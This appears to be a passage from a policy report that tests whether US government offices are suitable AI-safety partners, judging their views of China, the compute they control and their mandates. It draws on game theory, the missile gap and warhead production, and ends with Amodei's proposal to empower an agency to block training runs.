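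In the same draft, Stafford and colleagues show that making a technology safer can raise the overall risk, because a state that was holding back may decide the technology is now safe enough to use. In one example with enmity of 0.3, both states hold back from their most powerful version if each use carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster, but use it at every stage if the risk is below about 17%. An improvement from 21% to 16% would therefore make an eventual disaster more likely. They also find that safety research is more likely to help when enmity is high, since the states would deploy the technology anyway. By the same logic, it may be better to give a partial safety fix to an office that is certain to field a system than to one that is still hesitating.

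Other models address pausing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that advance until each decides to stop for good. If both companies are rational, know this about each other, and see immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point, because each knows that its rival will see it stop and follow. If news of a stop travels slowly, racing until disaster can become self-sustaining. If each company strongly suspects that its rival would never stop, racing until disaster is the only outcome. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows companies to slow down and resume. Restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities for a while, because one can build a large lead before the other responds. Both papers are about companies, but they suggest that the results may apply to the United States and China.

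Beliefs about timing may matter too. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which unsafe developers move faster and don't spend resources on precautions. In this model, whether to expect safe or unsafe behavior depends partly on how many steps remain before the goal. An official who claims that the goal is near can change how developers behave.

The target use rests on the argument that America should race whatever China does. In game theory, that would make racing a "dominant strategy", the better choice for each side no matter what the other chooses. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, partly on the ground that American racing makes Chinese racing more likely. If so, nobody can treat China's speed as fixed when deciding how fast to go. Game-theory models can't settle whether Chinese leaders would slow down if America did.

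The models differ on whether a close race is dangerous and whether openness helps. But in Armstrong's, Emery's and Stafford's models, enmity either raises the risk or leaves it unchanged. That is the best theoretical reason to mark down an office that presents China mainly as an opponent to beat. There is much less reason to reward or punish an office simply for publishing comparisons.

### The missile gap

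In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans concluded that the Soviets would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. This supposed "missile gap" remained an issue in American politics until 1961. It is a good case for the China test because several agencies estimated the gap from the same scarce evidence and got different numbers.

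At the time, the rules left most military intelligence to the armed services, according to the CIA's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of historical essays and documents. The services and the CIA contributed to a joint National Intelligence Estimate and recorded any dissents in footnotes. The table compares their forecasts of Soviet ICBMs ready on launchers with what the United States learned later.

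| Forecast | Air Force | CIA | Army and Navy | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made in late 1957, for 1960 | 500 | 100 | Not available | 2 at the end of 1960 |
| Made in 1960, for mid-1961 | 200 | 150 | 50 | 4 |
| Made in 1960, for mid-1963 | 700 | 400 | 200 | 105 to 120 in October 1963 |

The top row comes from the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, by the former intelligence official Greg Thielmann. A 1961 CIA memo, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, lists the forecasts for mid-1961. The forecasts for mid-1963 are in the August 1960 *National Intelligence Estimate*, which State Department historians have published.

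Day's *Of myths and missiles* gives the figure of four, which fits the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8–63*, a secret assessment from October 1963. By then satellites had photographed the Soviet Union thoroughly, and analysts had found that the first type of Soviet ICBM was deployed on only four launchers at a single site. They also counted 105 to 120 working launchers of all types, the figure in the bottom row. These totals exclude launchers at the Soviet test range.

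The Air Force would have received many of the new American missiles, and its forecast was the highest every time. Its forecast for mid-1961 was 50 times too high. CIA historians John and Joan Bird were not surprised that the service likely to benefit exaggerated the most. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so their low forecasts also served their interests. The Navy was building its own missile submarines, so its modest view of the Soviet threat was little evidence of restraint.

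Self-interest better explains why some agencies forecast more missiles than others than why the forecasts were so high. The CIA had no missiles to buy, yet its forecast for mid-1961 was more than 37 times too high. Even the Army and Navy expected 12 times too many. The agencies had very little evidence, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, deliberately misled them by bragging that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. Analysts had also tended to report how many missiles the Soviets could build, and politicians compared that with how many the Americans planned to build. Thielmann concludes that the Air Force gained from its inflated estimates but that its motives are hard to establish. The Birds' account also deserves some caution, because the CIA won a larger role in military intelligence by correcting the services' mistakes.

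How the agencies treated missing evidence reveals more than their totals do. By August 1960, analysts admitted in the joint estimate that they could not positively identify a single operational launch site outside the test range. The Army's intelligence chief argued in a footnote that much of this was evidence against a large Soviet force, and that setting it aside led to "unrealistic over-estimation". His Air Force counterpart argued instead that Soviet rulers wanted military superiority and so would build the missiles to get it. According to Day, Air Force analysts insisted that large numbers of ICBMs could be standing wherever American spy planes had not yet flown, and that the United States therefore needed large numbers of its own.

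The CIA's estimate was poor, but the agency kept looking for evidence that could prove it wrong. It flew the U-2 spy plane over the Soviet Union and developed the Corona satellites. The first fully successful Corona mission, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the country than all 24 U-2 flights. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. The joint estimate for mid-1961 had fallen to 50 to 100 launchers, and an intelligence paper from that year, published by the State Department, described even this as "probably too high". In September a new estimate cut the number again.

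Officials in the Eisenhower administration used the comparison in a third way. They accepted that the Soviets might have two or even three times as many ICBMs as the United States by 1963, according to Time's *The Coming Missile Gap*. This forecast was bad, but even while relying on it, Defense Secretary Thomas Gates argued that the country would not be left undefended, because its main deterrent was still its bombers.

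The Air Force grades as race-accelerating on this test because it treated the Soviet force as something to outbuild. Its near-term forecasts fell from 500 missiles for 1960 to 35 for the middle of that year, but they stayed above the CIA's, and its generals kept citing unphotographed territory as a reason to build more American missiles. The CIA grades as defensive despite its bad forecasts, because it used the comparison to decide what to look for and revised it when the evidence came in. Gates's argument was also defensive. The test separates the agencies sensibly here, and the race-accelerating one exaggerated the threat most. That is encouraging, but it is a single episode, and the grades are easy to assign in hindsight.

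Assigning them would have been harder in 1960, because the footnotes were top secret and outsiders had only leaks, speeches and budget requests. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap that year, although the head of the CIA had briefed him on Soviet missiles in July. An outsider could at least have noticed that Air Force generals used the gap to ask for missiles, while the defense secretary used it to argue for patience.

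The exaggeration helped lead the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic attack programs at the same time after Sputnik. By 1961, and probably as early as 1959, it had more ICBMs than the Soviet Union. But the lowest estimate of a rival is not always the best one. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, American forecasters later in the 1960s failed to foresee how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match the American force. A unit that habitually plays down China is not defensive either, since it will miss real threats.

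One practical lesson is to find out who produces the comparison. An office that writes its own estimate of China and then uses it to ask for money is in the Air Force's position. The comparison is more trustworthy if it comes from people whose budget doesn't depend on what it finds, or if rival analysts can publish a dissent.

### When the whole government is racing

Talk of an AI race should not be enough to give an agency a bad grade on this test, because nearly every agency would then fail and the test couldn't tell them apart. In July 2025 the White House published a national strategy, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which made beating other countries to AI dominance official policy. Since then, almost any federal AI document can be expected to mention the race, as the order creating the Genesis Mission does.

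Officials have good reasons to use the language of competition with China, whatever their office does. Budget reviewers want to see that a program supports the president's policy, so an engineer who wants money to protect a data center may well describe the work as helping America win. Sentences that any agency could have written don't help tell one agency from another, so a reader should cross them out and grade the rest.

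The Action Plan shows why this test works. It tells the Pentagon to adopt AI aggressively to stay ahead militarily. But it also calls for research into how AI models work and how to control them, and for a center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, where companies and agencies can share warnings about AI-related threats to critical infrastructure. A rival's progress gives the Pentagon a reason to field more AI under this plan, whereas the threat-sharing center would have plenty of work even if China stopped developing AI.

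Imagine three offices whose strategies all open with the words "America must win the AI race against China." One goes on to list security flaws in a popular Chinese model and gives agencies until June to remove it. Another explains that the American lead in chips allows eight weeks of testing before each new model enters service. The last promises to field twice as many autonomous drones as the Chinese military by 2028. Once the shared opening is gone, the first office is warning, the second is using its lead for caution, and the third has set a target. (Commerce's evaluations of Chinese models are a less clear-cut real example of the first kind.)

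When the text is vaguer, a researcher can ask what the office would do if its comparison turned out to be wrong, for example if China were a year further behind than the office believed. An office that relies on warnings would move people to a more urgent threat, and one that values caution would test for longer. If officials would instead call for pulling further ahead, the comparison never affected the decision. Past behavior is the best guide, so a researcher can look for a time when the estimate of China changed, as it did for the Soviet Union in 1961, and check whether the office's plans changed with it.

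The test will still misclassify some offices, probably more often by mistaking defensive ones for race-accelerating ones than the reverse. Defensive offices have to justify themselves in terms of the race with China, and their most careful warnings may be classified. An office that leaves the race out of its public documents is giving up an easy argument for more money, so the omission is stronger evidence of a defensive purpose now than it would have been before the Action Plan. That only holds for offices that publish a good deal. An office that says almost nothing in public should get no grade on this test until somebody has seen its budget justification or heard its director testify.

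## Third test: does the agency control frontier compute?

An agency that publishes almost nothing about China may still run a very large computer. The computer is harder to hide than a strategy because someone has to pay for the chips, the building and the electricity. The compute test uses evidence of that spending to assess what the agency could do under a less cautious director, and what it already has a reason to do.

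### Owning, renting and gatekeeping

An agency can control compute in three ways. It can own and run AI chips. It can rent a company's chips, by buying time on them or reserving a block in advance. Or it can have legal power to decide who else may have chips, for instance by refusing an export license. An essay in Tech Policy Press treats dependence on government purchasing, compute allocation and export controls as early steps in nationalizing AI. That may be right, but someone choosing a partner should consider each separately, because they affect an agency's behavior differently.

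Owning chips gives an agency a reason to build AI systems, even if nobody there cares about beating China. Chips lose value quickly as better ones come out, so a half-idle cluster looks wasteful at budget time, and managers look for work to fill it. The engineers they hired to run big training jobs also want to run some. Once the cluster is full, managers cite that as a reason to buy a larger one.

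Renting compute has a similar effect if the office has to pay for reserved time even when it goes unused. The pressure is weaker because the contract ends, and the office can let it lapse without having to justify an unused building.

A gatekeeper has no machine to fill. Its power is a means of slowing others down, including a company or country that is moving dangerously fast, and safety researchers can help it decide when to do so. But the same official can approve chips for a favored builder. Rivals also respond to being refused. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power after tighter American controls led to a pause in Nvidia's official exports. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI's growth.)

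On this test, an agency is defensive if it has no frontier compute, or if its only power over such compute is to deny it to others. It can still be defensive if it has a modest machine for testing models. An agency is race-accelerating if it owns or reserves frontier compute and uses most of it to train or deploy models. It is mixed if it has frontier compute but its records show that most of the computing time goes to testing, protection or unrelated science. An agency that can deny compute to others is also mixed if it steers chips to developers it wants to speed up.

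A defensive grade on this test is fairly weak evidence by itself, because an agency with no chips can still push others to deploy AI faster. The mandate test covers that case.

### How many chips are enough?

The time needed to train a model depends on how many arithmetic operations the training takes, how many chips there are, how fast each one is, and how much of that speed the engineers achieve in practice:

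days = operations needed ÷ (chips × operations per second per chip × share of speed achieved × 86,400)

Nvidia's widely used H100 chip can do roughly 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers. Chips never reach full speed in practice, because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. If they average 40% of full speed, 100,000 chips do 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second, so 10^26 operations take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With 10,000 chips they take about 290 days, and by then the model may be out of date.

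| Chips | Time for 10^25 operations | Time for 10^26 operations | Time for 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 1,000,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

A chip count from a press release needs correcting before it goes into this calculation. Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI converts them into "H100-equivalents", counting a million of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 million H100s. The chips also have to be in one system with fast connections, since ten distant clusters of 10,000 can't easily train one model together. A research laboratory may also give AI only part of its machine's time. If AI gets a third of the hours, the 29 days become 87.

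Frontier compute also includes enough chips to run a frontier model for many users, which requires a separate calculation. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token takes about two operations for every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) that the model uses to produce it. In a comment on the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov guesses that some of Anthropic's Claude Opus models use about 450 billion parameters at a time, which means roughly 10^12 operations per token. Chips are less efficient at producing text than at training. At an assumed 10% of full speed, 10,000 chips produce about a million tokens a second, enough for 20,000 people to use the model at once at 50 tokens a second each. A system that is too slow to train a frontier model can therefore still run one for a whole military command.

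### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10^26 training operations to decide which models count as frontier models, so the figure comes up often. It has become a poor dividing line. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published an essay on measuring AI progress (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to the summary of it in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new performance records.

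Kaplan's explanation is that better training methods have contributed more to recent progress than bigger training runs. According to a detailed Chinese-language account of the essay, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 operations, even if it didn't limit the speed of its own research.

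"Most" allows for exceptions, and Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models could have used more. Even so, an agency that couldn't reach 10^26 operations in a reasonable time might be able to train a model close to the best.

Lowering the threshold helps for a while, but training methods keep improving. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 that legal duties for large developers should start at 10^25 operations, as 机器之心 reports. 10,000 chips can reach that level in 29 days. Nesov guesses that the methods that became available in 2026 get about three times as much out of the same computing. After two such improvements, a model that now takes 10^26 operations would take about 1.1 × 10^25, and 10,000 chips could train it in 32 days.

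In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Emberson estimates that total capacity grows about 3.3 times a year, so a system has to grow about elevenfold in two years to keep its share. An agency's computer can fall far behind the largest ones and still become able to train a model that would have been the world's best two years earlier. Its size relative to the largest systems is useful for judging the risk of a race, but what it can train matters more for the risk of accidents or misuse.

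A workable rule is to look up how much compute the strongest current models took to train and ask whether the unit's system could supply that much within about three months. Three months is a judgment based on how quickly new models become outdated. If the strongest models take between 10^25 and 10^26 operations to train, the threshold is between 3,200 and 32,000 H100-class chips. A system above that range counts as frontier compute, and one below it almost certainly does not. For a system within the range, the reader needs to find out how much of it is available for AI and how many people it serves. The estimate needs redoing at least once a year.

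The size of the largest single training run can also be misleading. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers use huge amounts of it on experiments, on generating training data and on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the speed of software progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling the compute for experiments with the same researchers would then speed up progress by about 37%. An office with twenty medium-sized clusters but no giant one might therefore contribute a good deal to a race.

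Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and related infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). If an agency had $1 billion a year for compute, its whole annual budget would cover about nine days of Anthropic's spending at that rate.

These changes also weaken gatekeepers, because one that can stop a shipment of 100,000 chips will have more trouble noticing a shipment of 5,000. The forum user backslashN worries that agreements to monitor large clusters will fail if smaller, unmonitored ones are enough to train dangerous models. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need.

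### Governments own little of it

Private companies' share of the world's AI supercomputing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The total computing power of government and university clusters grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, while that of private clusters grew by a factor of 2.7.

Later figures from Epoch AI, which count chips rather than supercomputers, show that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google alone had about a quarter, equivalent to around 5 million H100s. Chinese companies had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

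The AI companies people usually think of as frontier developers mostly rent their computing power. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, nearly all of which belong to cloud companies. If OpenAI could put all of that computing power on a single training run at 40% efficiency, it would reach 10^26 operations in under two days.

An American agency that wants frontier compute will probably rent it, and ownership statistics won't show this. Epoch AI assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, and puts the US national laboratories in a category called "Other" along with many smaller buyers. Contract announcements and budget lines for cloud services are better places to look. A cloud contract that reserves AI chips and commits the agency to a minimum spend over several years deserves the same attention as a new data center.

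### Warhead production in the 1950s

Nuclear production gives the closest historical check on the idea that owning capacity creates a reason to use it. The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, owned the reactors and enrichment plants that made material for American warheads. The armed forces told it how many warheads they wanted. The government has since declassified the size of the stockpile:

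| Year | American nuclear warheads |
|---|---|
| 1950 | 299 |
| 1953 | 1,169 |
| 1956 | 3,692 |
| 1958 | 7,345 |
| 1960 | 18,638 |

The best-known account of this growth is *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), by the historian David Alan Rosenberg. President Truman approved three expansions of production between 1949 and 1952, after the first Soviet nuclear test and then during the Korean War. The new plants took years to build, so most of the resulting warheads were built under President Eisenhower.

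In Rosenberg's account, warhead production and the number of targets then drove each other up. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers, had a large say in choosing its own targets. Better intelligence revealed more targets, and the Soviet Union was building new airfields that the bombers would have to hit quickly. Planners also wanted a high probability of destroying each target, so they often assigned it more than one weapon. The longer list justified asking for more warheads. Because the plants could now supply them, nobody had to decide which targets were not worth a warhead.

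Outside checks were weak. Between 1951 and 1955 the command's leader, General Curtis LeMay, did not submit his yearly war plans to the Joint Chiefs of Staff for the review they required. In 1960, when Eisenhower had been president for nearly eight years, his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, examined the targeting plan. Eisenhower told an aide that the findings frightened the devil out of him.

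The Atomic Energy Commission's weapons program would rate as race-accelerating on the equivalent of this test, because it owned the production capacity and most of the output went to forces in the field. An outsider could have given it that rating eight to ten years before the stockpile's steepest growth. The number of warheads was secret, but the commission publicly announced its Savannah River plant in 1950 and moved the whole town of Ellenton, South Carolina, to make room for it.

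The historian Marc Trachtenberg, in *History and Strategy* (1991), puts less weight on capacity and more on Eisenhower's own thinking. Eisenhower believed that a major war with the Soviet Union would be nuclear from the start and that the United States would have to strike fast. He also saw nuclear weapons as a cheaper way to defend Europe than large armies. On this view, the government wanted a huge arsenal and built the plants to get one. Many of the new warheads were for short-range weapons and air defense, so the bombers' target list can't explain all of them. Navy leaders objected at the time that the air plan called for far more destruction than deterrence needed, though they had the same interests at stake as in the missile gap debate.

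Leaders can also cut production. In 1964 President Johnson reduced the output of enriched uranium by a quarter and announced the closing of four plutonium reactors, and the stockpile began to shrink after 1967. Production capacity probably removed the main reason to refuse the demand for warheads, rather than creating that demand. This still supports the test, because a safety partner needs an office that sometimes has a reason to refuse. But it is only one case, and a plant that enriches uranium for bombs has far fewer uses than a room of AI chips.

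### Doesn't an agency need compute to test models?

A safety agency has good reasons to want its own chips, and having the compute it needs to do its job shouldn't count against it. An agency can run some tests on the developer's machines, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company. But a developer that hosts the tests might learn what they are, and tests that involve nuclear secrets can't run on an ordinary company server.

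It doesn't need many of them. The table again assumes that a model uses 10^12 operations to produce each token, and that chips run at 40% of full speed when training and 10% when producing text. Training on a token takes about three times as many operations as producing one.

| Job | Operations | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Running a million tests of 100,000 tokens each | 10^23 | 280,000 |
| Retraining an existing model on 10 billion tokens, to see whether an attacker could remove its safeguards | 3 × 10^22 | 21,000 |
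| Training a frontier model from scratch | 10^26 | 69 million |
| Serving 20,000 people at once for a year | 3 × 10^25 | 88 million |

With 1,000 chips, a testing office could finish the million tests in about 12 days, but training the model would take about eight years. An agency that says it needs 100,000 chips for testing should be able to explain what kind of test takes a few hundred times as much computing as this very large batch. Serving a model to a big workforce uses even more chip-hours than training it, so an agency that fields models may stand out in the records even if it never trains one.

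Those records are the logs of who used the chips, for how long and for what. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for slowing AI development, describes a database in which a company would enter each job's type, user, model and chip-hours, then publish the totals. In the paper's illustration, research on making models more capable takes 66% of a company's compute normally and 20% when the company is holding back. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes publishing how developers allocate compute. Agencies could provide the same breakdown, and the Energy Department already names many of the projects that get time on its research supercomputers.

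A testing office's compute log should show many short jobs on models that other people trained. Training a model from scratch shows up as a single job that occupies most of the machine for weeks and processes trillions of tokens. Running models for a workforce shows up as steady use by thousands of accounts, with a dip at night.

Reinforcement learning is harder to spot because it also consists of huge numbers of short, scored attempts at tasks, so it can look like testing in a log of chip-hours. But training changes the model, so a useful log records every new version the office saves and what happens to it afterwards. A tester who strips a model's safeguards will also save a new version, but has no reason to send it to a combat command.

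Office staff can also mislabel jobs. Dean and Larsen argue that simple logging would fail against a company determined to cheat, but that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%. On a system of 100,000 chips, that is 6,000 chips, which would need about 480 days to reach 10^26 operations but only 48 to reach 10^25. Even good auditing may therefore miss a smaller training run.

Few security agencies will show an outsider a full log of their compute use, and some can't legally do so. Most could disclose roughly what percentage goes to testing, training and serving models without exposing any secret project, or give those figures to a congressional committee that can confirm them. If an agency with frontier compute won't do either, the safest assumption is that it uses the compute for whatever its mandate rewards.

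## Turning the three results into a decision about partnership

Because the three grades can conflict, anyone who wants to work with an office needs a rule for turning them into a decision.

### Three ways to combine the grades

The strictest rule is a veto, where one race-accelerating grade disqualifies an office. A veto is hard to argue around, which helps when an office is offering money or early access to a model. But one mistaken grade is enough to lose a good partner. Suppose each test wrongly gives a defensive office a race-accelerating grade 15% of the time (an invented figure), and that the mistakes are independent. A defensive office then has a 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 61%, chance of passing all three tests, so the veto turns away about 39% of defensive offices. A veto also applies the same standard to a small commitment, such as a phone call about a security hole, as to a large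 one, such as a ten-year contract.

A weighted sum is more lenient because good grades can offset a bad one. One version gives an office 2 points for each defensive grade, 1 for mixed and 0 for race-accelerating, with the mandate counting for 50% of the total, compute for 30% and comparisons with China for 20%. An office that must field AI by a deadline, but owns no chips and talks calmly about China, scores 0 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0. An office that is mixed on all three tests also scores 1.0. Someone with a new testing method should treat these two offices very differently, because the first would probably use the method to get approvals faster. The weights are also arbitrary. If the mandate and compute each count for 40%, the first office scores higher, 1.2 to 1.0.

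A better rule is to match the grades to the kind of partnership. Each kind gives the office something different, such as a warning, a method, a skilled employee or a legal power, and the grades matter as far as they show how the office would use it. Under this rule, a race-accelerating office can still get a warning about a dangerous fault but not a new legal power.

Matching is vulnerable to drift. For example, a group starts by sharing warnings, is invited to help with tests, then lends two people, and after three years depends on the office for a third of its income, though nobody decided that it should. People can also move a project into a lighter category by relabeling it, for instance by describing help with training a model as "testing". The rule works only if the partner checks the grades again at every step up in involvement.

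### What each kind of partnership needs

| Partnership, from least to most committing | What the office gains | Grades needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | A warning it can act on | Any, if the information helps repair a fault more than exploit it |
| Joint testing | Test methods and results | Defensive or mixed mandate; if race-accelerating, only for systems already in use |
| Placing staff | Skilled people and their good name | Defensive or mixed on all three tests |
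| Taking money | Influence over the partner's plans | Defensive mandate, and defensive or mixed on the other two tests |
| Backing new legal powers | Authority that outlasts the partnership | Defensive on all three tests, with limits written into the law |

If an office publishes too little to earn a grade on some test, it should count as race-accelerating on that test.

Threat information is the easiest to share, but a report of a software flaw also shows attackers how to exploit it. If the office might use the flaw in its own operations, a researcher can tell the software's maker first and the office once a fix is available.

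In joint testing, the main danger is that a clean result becomes a reason to deploy sooner. The grade for compute also matters, because an office that trains its own models can reuse a scored test as a reinforcement learning exercise. For example, it could use a test of whether a model can break into a network to train a model to do so. With such an office, the partner should run the tests itself and keep the questions private.

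Staff are harder to control than test questions because the office's managers assign their work. Someone hired to find faults may be helping to meet a deadline six months later, and secrecy rules may prevent colleagues outside the office from finding out. Funding has a slower effect. A group that gets half its income from one office will hesitate to publish a result the office dislikes, even if nobody there ever complains.

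An agency needs the best grades to receive new legal powers, because the partner cannot take those powers back and they pass to the next director and the next president. Unusually, the law granting the powers can also improve the agency's grades, for example by forbidding it to deploy models or own frontier compute.

### Weighing a particular project

Grades can rule a project out, but they don't show whether it is worth doing. A partner can judge that by roughly estimating what the project adds. The numbers in this example are invented.

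A safety group is considering a joint testing project. It thinks the project has a 20% chance of leading to a benefit of 10, such as the repair of a serious fault, and a 5% chance of speeding up a risky deployment, which would be a harm of 25. The expected benefit is 0.20 × 10 = 2 and the expected harm is 0.05 × 25 = 1.25, so the expected net gain is 0.75.

| Chance of speeding deployment | Expected cost | Net gain |
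|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 5% | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 8% | 2.00 | 0 |
| 10% | 2.50 | −0.50 |

The gain disappears at 8%, and nobody can reliably tell a 5% chance from an 8% chance. The calculation can still show the group which number its decision depends on. Here the group should focus on how the office would use a clean test result, and the mandate test is the best evidence about that.

The 5% should count only the acceleration that the project causes. If the office will field the system in March with or without the tests, the tests can't speed up deployment much, though they may still find the fault. Stafford and colleagues' model suggested the same logic for partial safety fixes, and this logic is why the table of partnerships makes an exception for systems already in use.

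Starting with a short trial can also be better than committing at once. Suppose the group thinks the chance of speeding deployment is equally likely to be 2% or 10%. Committing now would gain 1.5 if the chance is 2% and −0.5 if it is 10%, for an average of 0.5. If a trial could show which figure is right, the group could decline the partnership in the bad case and gain 0 instead of −0.5, which raises the average to 0.75. The trial is worth running if its downsides total less than the difference, 0.25. A new legal power can't be tested this way unless Congress writes a trial into the law.

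### The power to block a training run

Congress may soon have to consider a power of this kind. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an outline for federal legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on the use of AI to improve AI, and pacing the frontier. Amodei calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argues that developers have to slow down enough to get through the current period safely.

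VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that under the plan, the government could block training as well as releases, and a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, describes this as close to a license to train, because an agency could stop a model that was too capable for its safeguards even if it posed no imminent danger. No such law exists yet, though Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January and could pass a bill. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the White House to respond coolly.

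A safety group asked to support the plan should ask which kind of agency would hold the power. An agency that deploys AI buys it from the companies it would be judging. It could approve its own supplier's models without proper scrutiny, or threaten a company that refused its terms. The Pentagon has already labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over how the military may use the company's models. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, fears that officials with coercive powers would withhold approval of models to extract political concessions, and prefers the voluntary testing that the Commerce Department's center already does.

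An agency that treats China as a rival to beat would instead rarely use its power to block training runs, because its officials would see every blocked run as lost ground. An agency with frontier compute would have to judge its own training runs or exempt them.

The safest holder of the power to block is therefore an agency that tests models but does not buy, field or train them. Such an agency would know too little on its own. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the government has classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers, but lacks the usable arrangements for clearances and data sharing needed to use them in testing. Security agencies could supply the intelligence and run the classified tests without getting a vote on whether to block.

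Even a defensive agency needs limits. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared the regulator he had in mind to the Federal Aviation Administration. He would have restricted its blocking power to cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that makes those dangers worse, with protection against political favoritism. Amodei worried that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI. The framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay offers lawmakers several ways to restrain the agency:

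- It could act only on listed violations, such as a missing risk report, an evaluator with too little access, or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk. Its own opinion of a model would not be enough.
- It could have to ask a court for a remedy. When catastrophe looked imminent, it might impose a temporary one that would lapse unless a court upheld it.
- It could have to treat equally capable models alike, and companies could appeal quickly.

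These limits fit deployment better than training. An evaluator can examine a finished model, but a decision to block training has to rest on the model's predecessor, the developer's plans or a half-trained version. There is also less time to decide, because 100,000 chips can perform 10^26 operations in 29 days at the rate worked out earlier, and few lawsuits end that quickly. Parekh reports that Amodei's new plan calls for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions. A short stop that expires unless a judge approves it would probably suit training best, because a mistaken block would then delay a developer by weeks instead of causing it to lose a product.

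Other proposals would give the power to a different agency or not create it. OpenAI's June blueprint would require Commerce's center to evaluate models before release, but the center couldn't block them, and a developer could release a model if the center missed its deadline. Khan concludes that this check would be only as strong as the center's capacity. It would be hard to abuse, but a slow or underfunded center wouldn't stop any releases. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy run mandatory testing and would fine violators daily, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

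David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, objects to Amodei's whole approach as "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies would shape rules that keep competitors out. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that compliance costs are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", whereas businesses that make many small custom models cannot. The arithmetic supports him. If compliance costs $20 million a year (another invented figure), that is 0.2% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion and 40% for one earning $50 million.

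How much this matters depends on who has to comply. The plan applies only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh's companion post, *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026). Anthropic's June framework covers a developer only if it trains models with more than 10^25 operations and also either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. The $50 million company would almost certainly be exempt, and one just above the revenue threshold would pay 4%. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that Sacks conceded in October that some ideas in a bill he attributed to Anthropic could be reasonable for true frontier companies. But he expected its threshold of 10^25 operations to cover most of Silicon Valley eventually. That is a good argument against relying on a compute threshold alone, but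 a weak one against a bill that also has revenue and spending thresholds. A growing company would still face a sudden cost when it crossed them.

Sacks wants the leading companies to slow down on their own, and he wants product liability to discipline them. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he rejects an approval process that would replace liability. Amodei wants both an approval process and liability. He writes that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from lawsuits (quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz, 2026). Liability works poorly for a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth, because the company couldn't pay for the harm. A developer that slows down alone also can't make its rivals do the same.

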